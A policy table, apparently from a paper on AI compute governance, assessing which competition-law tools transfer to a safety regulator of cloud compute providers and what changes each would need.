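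### Which tools transfer

| Tool | Does it transfer? | Use for a safety regulator | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers to demand information | Yes | Checking records, matching customers, testing a provider's logs | Its own legal basis and regular reports |
| Independent compliance department | Yes | Keeping decisions about customers away from the sales team | None of substance |
| Market definition | With changes | Finding where customers could go | Count self-supply and every site with enough chips |
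| Designation of large companies | With changes | Extra duties for the biggest providers | A basic duty for everyone above a capacity threshold |
| Switching and interoperability remedies | With changes | Common data formats; a way out of providers that break the rules | Bind all providers first |
| Duty to supply | With changes | Keeping small and foreign customers with monitored providers | Exceptions for failed checks and written orders |
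| Merger control | With changes | Conditions on deals between clouds and developers | A public-interest ground for AI safety |
| Structural separation | With changes | Turning self-supply into rented compute | The cloud company must keep the chips |
| Negotiated commitments | With changes | Testing record keeping before a law applies | Outside checks and a date on which binding rules replace them |
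| Dominance and market-share thresholds | No | None as a test of who must report | Replace them with a count of chips |
| Harm to price and choice as the legal test | No | None as a reason to suspend a customer | Replace it with a breach of the safety rule |
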